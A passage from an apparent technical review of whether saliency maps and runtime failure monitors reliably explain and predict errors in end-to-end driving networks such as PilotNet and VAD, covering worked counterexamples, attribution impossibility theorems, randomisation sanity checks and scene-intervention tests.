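| Driving model | Events predicted by SRP (%) | Events predicted by the best other monitor (%) |
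|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| UniAD | 72.5 | 57.3 |
| VAD | 71.3 | 73.9 |

These figures are much lower than ThirdEye's 98 per cent, but the task is harder and includes traffic. They are also somewhat optimistic, because Liang and colleagues set the thresholds on the test routes themselves. With thresholds from separate routes, SRP predicted only 43.7 per cent of events for DriveTransformer, while a simple check on how much the car's plans and controls changed over time predicted 60.1 per cent. Even a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is high for a real car, since at the simulator's 20 frames per second it means an average of one false alarm per second, although false alarms would probably come in clusters.

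The success of that simple check raises the question of whether a monitor needs the model's internal values. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, studied this with recorded driving and two models, VAD and the lane-mapping network LaneSegNet. For each model, they trained one monitor on its internal values, another on information available from outside the model, and a third on both. For VAD, the outside information was the car's motion, the navigation command and the planned path.

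They measured performance by the chance that a random failure gets a higher score than a random success, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Failure to predict | Internal values | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD: path over 2 m from the driver's, on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| VAD: planned path touches the road boundary | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| LaneSegNet: large error in lane shape | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |

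The internal values predicted failures well, but adding them to the outside information produced no statistically clear improvement. The boundary test is particularly useful because the monitor with outside information had no access to the map that defines the boundary. Advani and colleagues note that more elaborate monitors might still extract extra information from the internal values, and that their VAD tests were open-loop.

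When either a large path error or a collision counted as a failure, a monitor using VAD's internal values scored 0.844. That was better than outside monitors using the car's motion and command (0.753) or the planned path and command (0.815), but an outside monitor using motion, path and command together scored 0.900. Anyone who had compared the internal values with only one of the weaker monitors would have concluded that access to the model's internals was necessary.

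They also found that the navigation command alone scored 0.795 at predicting errors in the car's heading. Such errors are common in turns and rare on straight roads, so a monitor can do well by recognising turns. On sharply curved paths, every monitor performed close to chance. Mohseni and colleagues' monitor could have used the same shortcut, because PilotNet's errors also grew in sharp turns.

A saliency map is computed from the same internal values, usually with much of the detail averaged away, so it should be tested the same way. Chen's, Mohseni's and Stocco's teams compared their monitors mainly with others that use camera images. To show that the maps add useful information, they would need to give the map to a monitor that already receives the car's speed, recent steering and planned output, and measure how many more failures it predicts at the same false-alarm rate.

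## What the mathematics of saliency maps can and cannot guarantee

Suppose an engineer sees a bright lane edge in a saliency map and concludes that the model steers by it. This implies that the steering would change if the edge were somewhere else and the rest of the scene stayed the same. But the software computed the map from one recorded frame, so the engineer needs an argument that connects the map to how the model would steer in frames the camera never recorded. For several kinds of map, a little mathematics is enough to tell whether such an argument is possible.

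### One VisualBackProp map, two steering heads

Write A¹ to Aᴸ for the outputs of the convolutional layers, V for the VisualBackProp procedure and h for the steering head:

$$M(x)=V\big(A^1(x),\dots,A^L(x)\big),\qquad s(x)=h\big(A^L(x)\big)$$

The head h helps determine the steering s, but it doesn't appear in the formula for the map M. Two networks with the same convolutional layers therefore always have the same map, even if their heads differ.

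For example, let the last convolutional layer have two feature maps, each a row of five cells at positions −2 to 2 from left to right. Map E has a 4 at the position of the lane edge and zeros elsewhere. Map S does the same for the shadow of a roadside barrier. One network's head reads only E and the other's reads only S:

$$s_E=\tfrac14\sum_p p\,E_p,\qquad s_S=2+\tfrac14\sum_p p\,S_p$$

Both networks trained on morning drives, when the shadow always fell two cells to the left of the edge.

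| Time of day | Edge position | Shadow position | Average of E and S | Steering, edge head | Steering, shadow head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 1 | −1 | 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Afternoon | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the afternoon the second car turns too far to the right. The two networks have the same saliency map in every frame, with the lane edge and the shadow equally bright, so the maps cannot show that only one of the networks steers by the lane edge.

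Grad-CAM takes the head into account, but only through each feature map's average gradient. The gradient of the edge head with respect to cell p of map E is p/4, which averages to zero over the positions −2 to 2. Both feature maps get a weight of zero, and the saliency map is blank. A real head would rarely be so symmetrical, but any head that steers by position will have gradients of opposite sign on the left and right, and averaging them discards much of the relevant information. The full cell-by-cell gradient distinguishes the two heads.

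In practice, the head is not random, because training adjusts it together with the convolutional filters to reduce the steering error. The features that survive training should therefore mostly be useful for steering. In two frames with shadows across the road, Bojarski and colleagues found that the map highlighted the lane markings in the gaps between the shadows, where the paint was visible.

This makes it more likely that a bright region matters, but it can't guarantee it. If the head ignores map S, the chain rule gives the filters behind S no push in any direction:

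$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial S_p}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial S_p}=0$$

Here J is the training loss. An unused feature can therefore persist throughout training unless something else, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks it. Joint training also can't help with the shadow in the example, because on morning drives the shadow predicted the steering just as well as the edge did.

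### The theory behind VisualBackProp

VisualBackProp's inventors also gave a theoretical justification. They treat the network as a system of pipes in which each pixel's value flows through the layers. The weights amplify the flow, and the biases drain some of it. A pixel X with value γ(X) then contributes

$$\phi(X)=\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}\frac{a_e}{a_e+b_e}\,w_e$$

where P runs over all the paths from the pixel to the last convolutional layer, e over the connections on a path, w is a connection's weight, and a and b are the activation and bias of the neuron it leads to. Their theorem states that VisualBackProp computes something similar, up to a constant c:

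$$\phi_{\text{VBP}}(X)=c\,\gamma(X)\sum_{P}\prod_{e\in P}a_e$$

The two formulas differ by a factor of w/(a + b) for every connection. Bojarski and colleagues argue that this factor matters little when the filters are small, because there are then few paths. But the weights also carry the signs of the contributions. Suppose a lane pixel and a shadow pixel, both with value 1, feed a single neuron with weights 2 and −1 and no bias. The neuron's activation is 1, and the true contributions are 2 and −1. VisualBackProp gives both pixels the same score, even though each has only one path to the neuron. In a footnote, Bojarski and colleagues leave open whether the true contribution at least tends to rise with the computed one.

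Even the exact formula would measure only a contribution to the last convolutional layer. According to the paper's abstract, however, the theory confirms that the method finds pixels that jointly "contribute to the prediction". The team's experiment with shifting the highlighted pixels gives better evidence about steering and doesn't depend on the theorem.

### Attention weights and routing

Attention weights leave a similar gap. Later layers work with the weighted sum of the image cells' contents. If those layers are linear, to keep things simple, the steering is

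$$s=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(u\cdot v_i)$$

where v is a cell's content and u describes how the later layers turn content into steering. The weight α sets how much of the content moves on. It doesn't reflect what that content is worth to the steering, which is u · v.

Suppose a bush has an attention weight of 0.8 and a content value of 0, while the lane edge has a weight of 0.2 and a content value of 10. The steering is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. All of it comes from the lane edge, though the bush is four times as bright on the map. Deleting the bush would shift its weight to the lane edge and raise the steering to 10, so the bush affects how sharply the car turns but not which way.

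Many different sets of weights can also give the same output. Suppose a step uses weights to combine 180 tokens, the number Alpamayo 1 has for each camera image, into a list of 64 numbers. Keeping all 64 numbers fixed and the weights' total at 1 gives 65 equations in 180 unknowns, so the weights could shift slightly in at least 115 independent directions without changing anything downstream.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found such freedom in trained language models, where very different attention weights gave equivalent predictions. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), a survey, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that it was difficult to train a network to use such divergent weights, and that success depended on the task. This is a fair point, since training may not produce every set of weights that would work. Naim and Asher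 (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, reject the formal arguments against attention. They isolate the part of an attention matrix that affects the output and find that it plays a causal role in several language tasks. Their defence applies to this filtered matrix, but driving papers usually display the raw one. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, took a middle position, that attention predicts importance only noisily.

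An attention weight of exactly zero blocks a cell's content at that step, but in a transformer the content may still affect the steering through another step or a neighbouring token.

### When either lane edge is enough

A gradient map covers the whole network, including the head, but only at one point. Let x₁ and x₂ be the strength of the evidence for the left and right lane edges, from 0 to 1, and let the output f be the strength of the car's lane-keeping correction:

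$$f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1+x_2,\,1)$$

| Left edge | Right edge | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

When both edges are clear, the sum is 2, well past the point where the output stops rising. Fading either edge slightly doesn't change the output, so both gradients are zero and the map is black. Removing either edge completely doesn't change the output either. But the network depends entirely on the lane edges, and removing both does change the output. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to criticise both gradients and tests that remove one input at a time.

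The model here steers by the lane edges, but the engineer's claim that it steers by the left edge is false if it means that losing that edge would change the steering. Discovering the model's reliance on the lane edges by removing parts of the image requires trying combinations of parts. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) argues that finding out what a model relies on requires changing the input or searching over subsets of it. The last convolutional layer of the 2020 PilotNet has 40 cells per feature map. Dividing the image the same way gives 40 single regions to remove, 780 pairs and about a trillion subsets in all.

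Shrikumar and colleagues instead compare the input with a reference input, such as a road without lane edges. Integrated gradients, a related method, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference x′, also called the baseline, to the actual input:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,dt$$

Along the line from the reference (0, 0) to (1, 1), each gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so each edge scores 0.5. The scores add up to the total change in the output. But if the reference is a road with only a right edge, (0, 1), the output is 1 all along the line and both edges score 0. Both results are correct, but they measure changes from different references, so a reader who doesn't know the reference can't tell which change the scores describe.

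The problem is worse for a network that corrects only as strongly as the weaker edge allows, f = min(x₁, x₂). Suppose the left edge has strength 0.9 and the right edge 0.8. The right edge is weaker all along the line from the reference (0, 0), so it scores 0.8 and the left edge scores 0, even though removing the left edge alone would cut the output from 0.8 to 0. SHAP, another popular method, adds the inputs in every possible order and averages each one's effect, which gives both edges 0.4.

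One way around this problem is to score groups of inputs together. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring inputs separately fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and that scoring groups can succeed. In the first example, the pair of edges would get a score of 1. This approach still requires a person or an algorithm to choose the groups.

Redundant cues also cause trouble when engineers retrain a model. On roads of constant width w, a network that steers by the left edge at position ℓ behaves exactly like one that steers by r − w, where r is the position of the right edge. Training could produce either network, depending on the random starting weights. A faithful ranking must put the left edge first for one and the right edge first for the other, so it changes if retraining switches the edge used. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and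 Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof of a general version: when inputs are correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, survive retraining and rank every input without ties all at once. They recommend averaging the scores of 25 or more retrained models, which produces a tie between equivalent inputs. The tie describes the training process fairly, but it doesn't show which edge the network in the car uses.

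### Shifting the pixel values

Software can store the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 to 1 or from −1 to 0. The choice makes no difference to the driving if the first layer's bias compensates for it. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether it makes a difference to the maps. They added a fixed shift m to every image and changed the bias b accordingly:

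$$w\cdot(x+m)+\big(b-w\cdot m\big)=w\cdot x+b$$

The shifted network has the same gradients as the original and computes the same values from the first layer on, but methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel value can give different results. For example, a neuron that responds to the contrast between a white lane line and grey asphalt might have weights 0.5 and −0.5 and no bias. A shift of −1 leaves this bias at 0.

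| Brightness scale | Line pixel | Asphalt pixel | Score of line | Score of asphalt | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model seems to steer by the line on the first scale and by the asphalt on the second, where the line disappears from the saliency map. Its behaviour is identical on both scales, and the neuron actually uses the difference between the line and the asphalt.

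Kindermans and colleagues ran the experiment on a network that reads handwritten digits. Plain gradients passed, while gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation failed. Integrated gradients passed with a black image as the reference and failed with an image of zeros. The team then designed a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear in the maps of a digit, and integrated gradients failed with both references. SmoothGrad got the same result as the method it was smoothing.

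VisualBackProp passes the test automatically because the shift leaves every feature map unchanged. It passes for both heads in the shadow example, so the test is very easy to pass.

Later papers have answered the result fairly convincingly. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) objects that the test shifted the image but not the zero reference. If both shift together, the difference x − x′ stays the same, and so do the scores. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) formally requires the reference to shift with the image, and compares this to converting a model from Fahrenheit to Celsius, where the reference temperature has to be converted too. The cat example therefore shows the risk of careless references more than a flaw in integrated gradients. Choosing the reference is still a problem. In a camera image, zero may mean black before normalisation and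 mid-grey after it, and a black patch of road is not neutral for a driving network. *FRInGe* (2026) describes several attempts to make the choice less arbitrary by averaging over many references or weighting the suitable ones.

When a model chooses among options, its gradient maps can also change while its output stays the same. Suppose a planner scores several candidate paths and converts the scores to probabilities with a softmax. Adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds the gradient of g to every score's map. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) uses this to change a classifier's gradient maps arbitrarily. A map of the difference between two paths' scores doesn't change, because g cancels. The problem also doesn't affect a single steering number like PilotNet's, which doesn't pass through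 a softmax.

### The impossibility theorems

In these examples, individual methods fail on individual functions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a whole class of methods must fail in this way. The class has two defining properties:

- A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its average output over the baseline.
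- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies partly outside the range of changes being considered. Finally, it assumes that the class of possible models includes models that behave in any way of interest near the current input and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Ordinary ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this last assumption.

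A case with one input shows most of the proof. Let x be the position of the lane edge, with x = 1 in the current frame and a baseline of 0. The engineer wants to know whether the steering output f(x) changes as x varies between 0.8 and 1.2. Because x is the only input, completeness requires its score to equal f(1) − f(0).

| Steering rule f(x) | Between 0.8 and 1.2 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25x up to x = 0.8, then 1 | Ignores the edge | 1 |
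| x | Follows the edge | 1 |
| 1 − 0.25x up to x = 0.8, then x | Follows the edge | 0 |

Suppose the engineer sees a score of 1 and concludes with probability t that the model follows the edge. The engineer is then right with probability t for the second rule and 1 − t for the first. These probabilities add up to 1 whatever t is, as they would for someone who tossed a coin without computing a score. By linearity, the argument extends to models with many inputs, because adding functions of the other inputs doesn't change this score.

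In general, call the worst-case probability of recognising a model that follows the edge the sensitivity, and the worst-case probability of recognising one that ignores it the specificity. For any complete and linear method and any way of interpreting its scores,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

"No better than guessing" applies to the worst model in the class. It doesn't imply that half of all maps are wrong, and an engineer who knows something about the network beyond its architecture may do better than guessing.

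Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical cases. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, the sign of the score was wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They trained image classifiers on three standard datasets and tested whether saliency methods could tell if brightening a pixel would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that pixel. All the methods they tried, including plain gradients and SmoothGrad, performed close to chance. These experiments used single pixels, and a lane edge covers hundreds, so they are weaker evidence about whole objects, although the theorem does extend to groups of inputs.

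VisualBackProp, Grad-CAM, raw gradients and attention weights are not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. They have the separate problems already described.

### Questions that remain answerable

For a linear model, all the common methods give the right answer. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any differentiable model, the gradient reliably distinguishes inputs that matter from inputs that don't, provided the change to the input is small enough. This is an advantage over integrated gradients and SHAP. A gradient can support the claim that the steering would respond if the lane edge moved very slightly.

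The more slowly a gradient changes, the farther from the input it can predict the model's output. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some behaviour on other inputs that the prediction alone would have allowed. If we know only that the model is differentiable, no finite number of gradients is informative. Gradients become informative if we also know that they are bounded and change at a rate of at most β. Changing the input by t then changes the output by the gradient times t, give or take βt²/2. If the gradient is 0.5 degrees per pixel and β is 0.02, moving the lane edge by 5 pixels changes the steering by 2.5 degrees, give or take 0.25.

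PilotNet doesn't meet this condition because its ReLUs make the gradient jump, so no finite β exists. A gradient that is stable around the current frame would be enough, but someone has to check that it is. The theorems also cover only tabular data, and Günther and colleagues leave images to later work. They still consider such explanations useful for debugging. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, recommends them for triage and initial audits but not as the only account of what a model computes.

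For larger changes, the dependable method is to change the input and run the model again. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. The engineer tries n random changes within a range δ and wants to detect any response of at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that never raises a false alarm and detects the response with probability

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

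If the steering changes by at most 1 degree per pixel, the range is 10 pixels and the smallest response of interest is 0.5 degrees, the formula gives 99 per cent after 44 runs, or about a second and a half at PilotNet's 30 frames per second. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary independently. In the paper's own example, with ten pixels, the test needs roughly 20,000 runs, which would take PilotNet 11 minutes. Moving the whole lane edge as one object therefore takes far fewer runs than varying its pixels separately. The engineer also needs a trustworthy value for L, the limit on how much the steering can change per pixel, because the first test would need 459 runs instead of 44 if that limit were 10 degrees.

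## Tests that randomise the network or its training labels

An engineer can test a saliency map by changing either the image or the network. To test it by changing the network, the engineer computes the map for a frame, replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers, and recomputes the map for the same frame. Everything the network learned in training is stored in its weights, so if the two maps are nearly identical, the first cannot contain much information about what the network learned.

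An edge detector is the extreme case, because it marks every sharp change of brightness in an image without using a neural network. On a road frame, it would trace the lane lines, the kerb and the outlines of cars whether the driving network was well trained or broken.

Only a failed test is conclusive, because a map can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that used the weights to seed a random-number generator and displayed the numbers as a map would produce a completely different map whenever the weights changed. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) notes that some saliency maps also change while the network's output stays the same.

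### The 2018 tests

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a standard procedure in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They used Inception v3, a large image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and small classifiers trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

In the weight test, they randomised the layer nearest the output, then the next one down as well, and so on until the whole network was random, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others trained. In the label test, which used only the digit and clothing images, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of them. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

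They compared maps using four measures: rank correlation with the signs of the scores, rank correlation without the signs, structural similarity (SSIM), and how well the directions of edges match. Maps compared with random noise scored close to 0 on all four.

| Method | After randomising weights | After shuffling labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes and breaks up |
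| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Object stays visible, signs change | Object stays visible, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Digit stays highlighted |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | – |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU on the way back, which gives clean, attractive maps. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies one of these maps by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues computed guided backpropagation maps of one hand X-ray for a network trained to estimate a child's age and for the same network with random weights. The two maps were virtually indistinguishable.

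A two-pixel example reproduces the mixed result for gradient × input. Suppose a lane-line pixel has a brightness of 0.9 and an asphalt pixel 0.2. If the trained network's gradients are 0.5 for the line and 0.4 for the asphalt, the scores are 0.45 and 0.08. If random weights give gradients of −0.6 and 0.5, the scores are −0.54 and 0.10. The line's score has changed sign, so a measure that takes sign into account shows a large change. But many displays show absolute values, and in those the line is brightest both times because it was brightest in the image.

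Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. Its maps of Inception v3, compared using SSIM, stayed about as similar to the originals after randomisation as those of the two guided methods that failed.

Driving papers sometimes cite these tests for more than they support. *Vision-Language Fusion for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (Patapati, Srinivasan and Ambati, 2025) uses them to argue against maps computed after the fact and gives Grad-CAM as an example, although Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passed. The 2025 paper also claims that Grad-CAM sometimes brightens road edges that a driving policy never used. It cites a survey for this, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021), but names no network, dataset or test in which it happened. The claim is believable, but it shouldn't count as a finding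 until someone identifies the experiment behind it.

### Why a random network can highlight a lane line

A convolutional network can act as an edge detector before it is trained. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network with one filter, a ReLU and a final sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU is active. In a uniform area the ReLU is active at every position or at none, so all pixels get the same gradient. Near an edge it is active at only some positions, so the gradients differ.

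For example, take a row of pixels that crosses a lane line, and a filter with the arbitrary weights −0.9, 0.4 and 0.7:

$$\text{brightness}=(0.2,\;0.2,\;0.2,\;0.9,\;0.9,\;0.2,\;0.2,\;0.2)$$

$$\text{gradient}=(0.2,\;0.2,\;0.2,\;1.1,\;0.7,\;-0.9,\;-0.5,\;0.2)$$

The line and its right-hand border stand out even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only tentatively that deeper networks behave the same way.

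A failed randomisation test can be hard to interpret. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that an MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network's map may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network's map should highlight it because it determines the answer. The two maps then agree, and the saliency method fails the test because of the task used.

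Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the most visible thing isn't always the right answer. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object that was on a fixed list of five, which included espresso. The random network's maps highlighted both photographs, while the trained network's highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation passed this test and another in which the network had to tell whole digits from digits missing their lower half. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they doubt that the randomisation test is strong enough to choose between methods. They present only sample maps for two methods, so their evidence shows that guided backpropagation can respond to training, but not how reliably it does.

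Road images have the same problem as MNIST, because lane lines are among the sharpest edges in the frame and are also what a good network should use. If the saliency maps for a trained and a random network both highlight lane lines, the method may be insensitive to the weights, or it may be correctly showing what the trained network uses.

### Noise and surviving layers

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the weight-randomisation test can rank methods in nearly the opposite order from a test that changes the image. They blurred the highest-scoring patches of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the classifier's confidence fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of layer-wise relevance propagation did clearly better than plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, but in the weight-randomisation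 test guided backpropagation did worse than all three.

Noise is part of the explanation. SSIM includes the covariance of the two maps, which is zero on average for unrelated noise. A method that produced pure noise would therefore get an almost perfect score in the weight test. Gradient maps of ReLU networks contain a lot of noise, which improves their scores somewhat.

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves the early layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to a patch of sky, no later layer can, whether trained or random, and a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong features tend to stay strong under random weights too. If one group of neurons is ten times as active as another of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, the weaker group's total exceeds it only about 3 per cent of the time.

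Shortcut connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged, have a similar effect. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a network with such connections, its outputs stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. Its maps barely changed, which was correct given how similar the outputs were. The 2020 version of PilotNet also has shortcut connections, so the same caution would apply to it. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects a map at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

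Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, revised the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomises the network from the input upwards. This removed some of the gradient methods' advantage, but the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version randomises the whole network and, instead of measuring similarity, measures how much more disordered the map becomes, using the entropy of a histogram of its scores. None of the ten methods did best on every task. The histogram ignores position, so this version would register no change if a map's bright pixels all moved from the lane to the sky.

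Researchers still use the weight test, usually as one check among several. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) calls it a complementary diagnostic, and reports a rank correlation of about 1.00 for one of its own methods after randomising a classifier's last three layers. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises every layer, so no trained layers remain. Its maps look somewhat like an edge detector's output, but across 100 photographs the regions selected with trained and random weights overlapped by only 4 per cent. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both the weight test and the label test to networks that locate objects, a task closer to driving than classifying photographs.

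### Networks trained on random steering angles

VisualBackProp would automatically fail the early steps of the standard weight-randomisation test, because its maps don't use PilotNet's three fully connected layers. Randomising those layers would ruin the steering output without changing the map. The test becomes informative only when it reaches the convolutional layers.

The label test avoids this difficulty because training on different labels changes the convolutional layers too. Chen and colleagues, whose safety monitor depends on VisualBackProp maps, ran a small version of it in 2019. They trained one steering network on the angles recorded with each image and another on random angles, then computed each network's map for the same image from their indoor track. They concluded that VisualBackProp can pick out key areas, such as the edge of the road, when the training data is meaningful.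 They repeated the comparison in 2020 with an image from the Udacity road data.

The maps differ, which is evidence that VisualBackProp is more than an edge detector. But Chen and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and each version shows a single image without a similarity score. A network trained on random angles may also learn very little. Unless it memorises the angles, it does best by outputting their average for every image, which requires no road features. The comparison may therefore be between a network that learned something and one that learned almost nothing. It can't show whether VisualBackProp would distinguish a network that steers by the lane edge from one that steers by a shadow.

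A full test would need several comparisons, each over hundreds of frames:

| Maps to compare | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Two networks trained on real angles from different starting weights | How much maps vary between networks that both steer well |
| Real angles and random angles | Whether the map depends on the steering labels |
| Trained weights and random weights | Whether the map depends on the weights |
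| A random network's map and an edge detector's output | How much of the picture comes from the image alone |

It would also need many random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats each one as a sample of what a saliency method produces when there is nothing to explain. With B such samples, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme by chance) is

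$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{B+1}$$

The lowest possible p-value is 0.5 with one random network for comparison and 0.048 with 20. Training 20 networks of PilotNet's size would take little computing today. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of models that predict weather and other Earth systems, comes closer to this standard. It uses five sets of random weights and 50 randomly chosen predictions, and also compares each map with the model's input to check whether the map is mostly a copy of it.

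Driving researchers could also use Yona and Greenfeld's design. Roadworks often leave old white lines beside temporary yellow ones. Researchers could train one network to follow the white lines and another to follow the yellow ones, using the same images. A useful saliency method should highlight different lines for the two networks, whereas an edge detector would highlight both sets of lines in either case.

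### Cues that nobody suspects

A saliency map can depend on a network's weights and still do little to reveal that the network relies on the wrong thing. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately training faulty networks. They added a cue to the training images of one class only, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of the youngest children. The other cues were stripes and a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85 per cent of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10 per cent of the time.

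The next table shows how closely saliency maps of images with the tag matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The measure is SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | X-rays, faulty network | X-rays, normal network | Dog photos, faulty network | Dog photos, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
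| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag for both the faulty and the normal networks. On dog photos, the gradient map matched the tag slightly better when the network ignored the tag. A bright tag is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, and the same may be true of a bright shadow in a driving network's map. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there. Blur, like haze on a windscreen, covers a wide area and has no outline to highlight.

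An engineer who doesn't suspect a cue may also never look at an image that contains it. If a network steers by a fence on its training route, its maps of streets without fences can't highlight the fence. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the cue, and concluded that the maps give no clear warning. Their evidence is less decisive, because the two networks' gradient maps for X-rays were only weakly similar (SSIM 0.37). But gradient maps may differ between any two separately trained networks, and an engineer with only one network would have nothing to compare it with.

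They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who saw no explanation gave the faulty network a median of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible false cues, so the maps made people a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject the network. Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. That group had received both the warning and an explanation that measures how much a network depends on concepts chosen in advance, including the false cue.

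Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to the similarity scores. In a toy example, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, and ideal heatmaps scored 1.000, so a high score can mean very little. They instead trained a classifier to judge from a single explanation whether the network behind it was faulty. With heatmaps of simple shapes, the classifier was right 83 per cent of the time when the cue was a stripe and 72 per cent when it was noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For images of the affected class without the stripe, it was right 90 per cent of the time.

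The heatmaps evidently contain information about faults that people often can't see. But for each cue, the classifier learned from 70 faulty and 70 normal networks built by researchers who knew the cue. An engineer who has never suspected the fence as a cue doesn't have such networks to train a classifier on.

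## Tests that change the scene and watch the driving output

Changing the image tests a saliency map more directly than changing the network's weights. If a map highlights a lane line as the reason for a turn, moving the line should change the steering, and moving something dark in the map should not. A controlled change like this, called an intervention, works with any kind of map and can also show what a network relies on when there is no map. The result depends on what the engineer changes and whether the altered scene still resembles a road.

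### Shifting what PilotNet's map highlights

Bojarski and colleagues checked PilotNet's maps in 2017 by moving the highlighted parts of the image. They selected every pixel whose VisualBackProp score exceeded a threshold and widened the selected regions by 30 pixels. They shifted only these regions sideways in one set of images, only the background in a second, and the whole image in a third. For each size of shift, they recorded the median change in PilotNet's steering output over 200 images.

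Shifting the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the shift, and nearly as much as shifting the whole image did. Shifting the background had a much smaller effect. So in a typical frame, the widened regions together contain most of what determines the steering. The test runs the whole network, including the steering head that VisualBackProp leaves out, so it is much better evidence than how the maps look.

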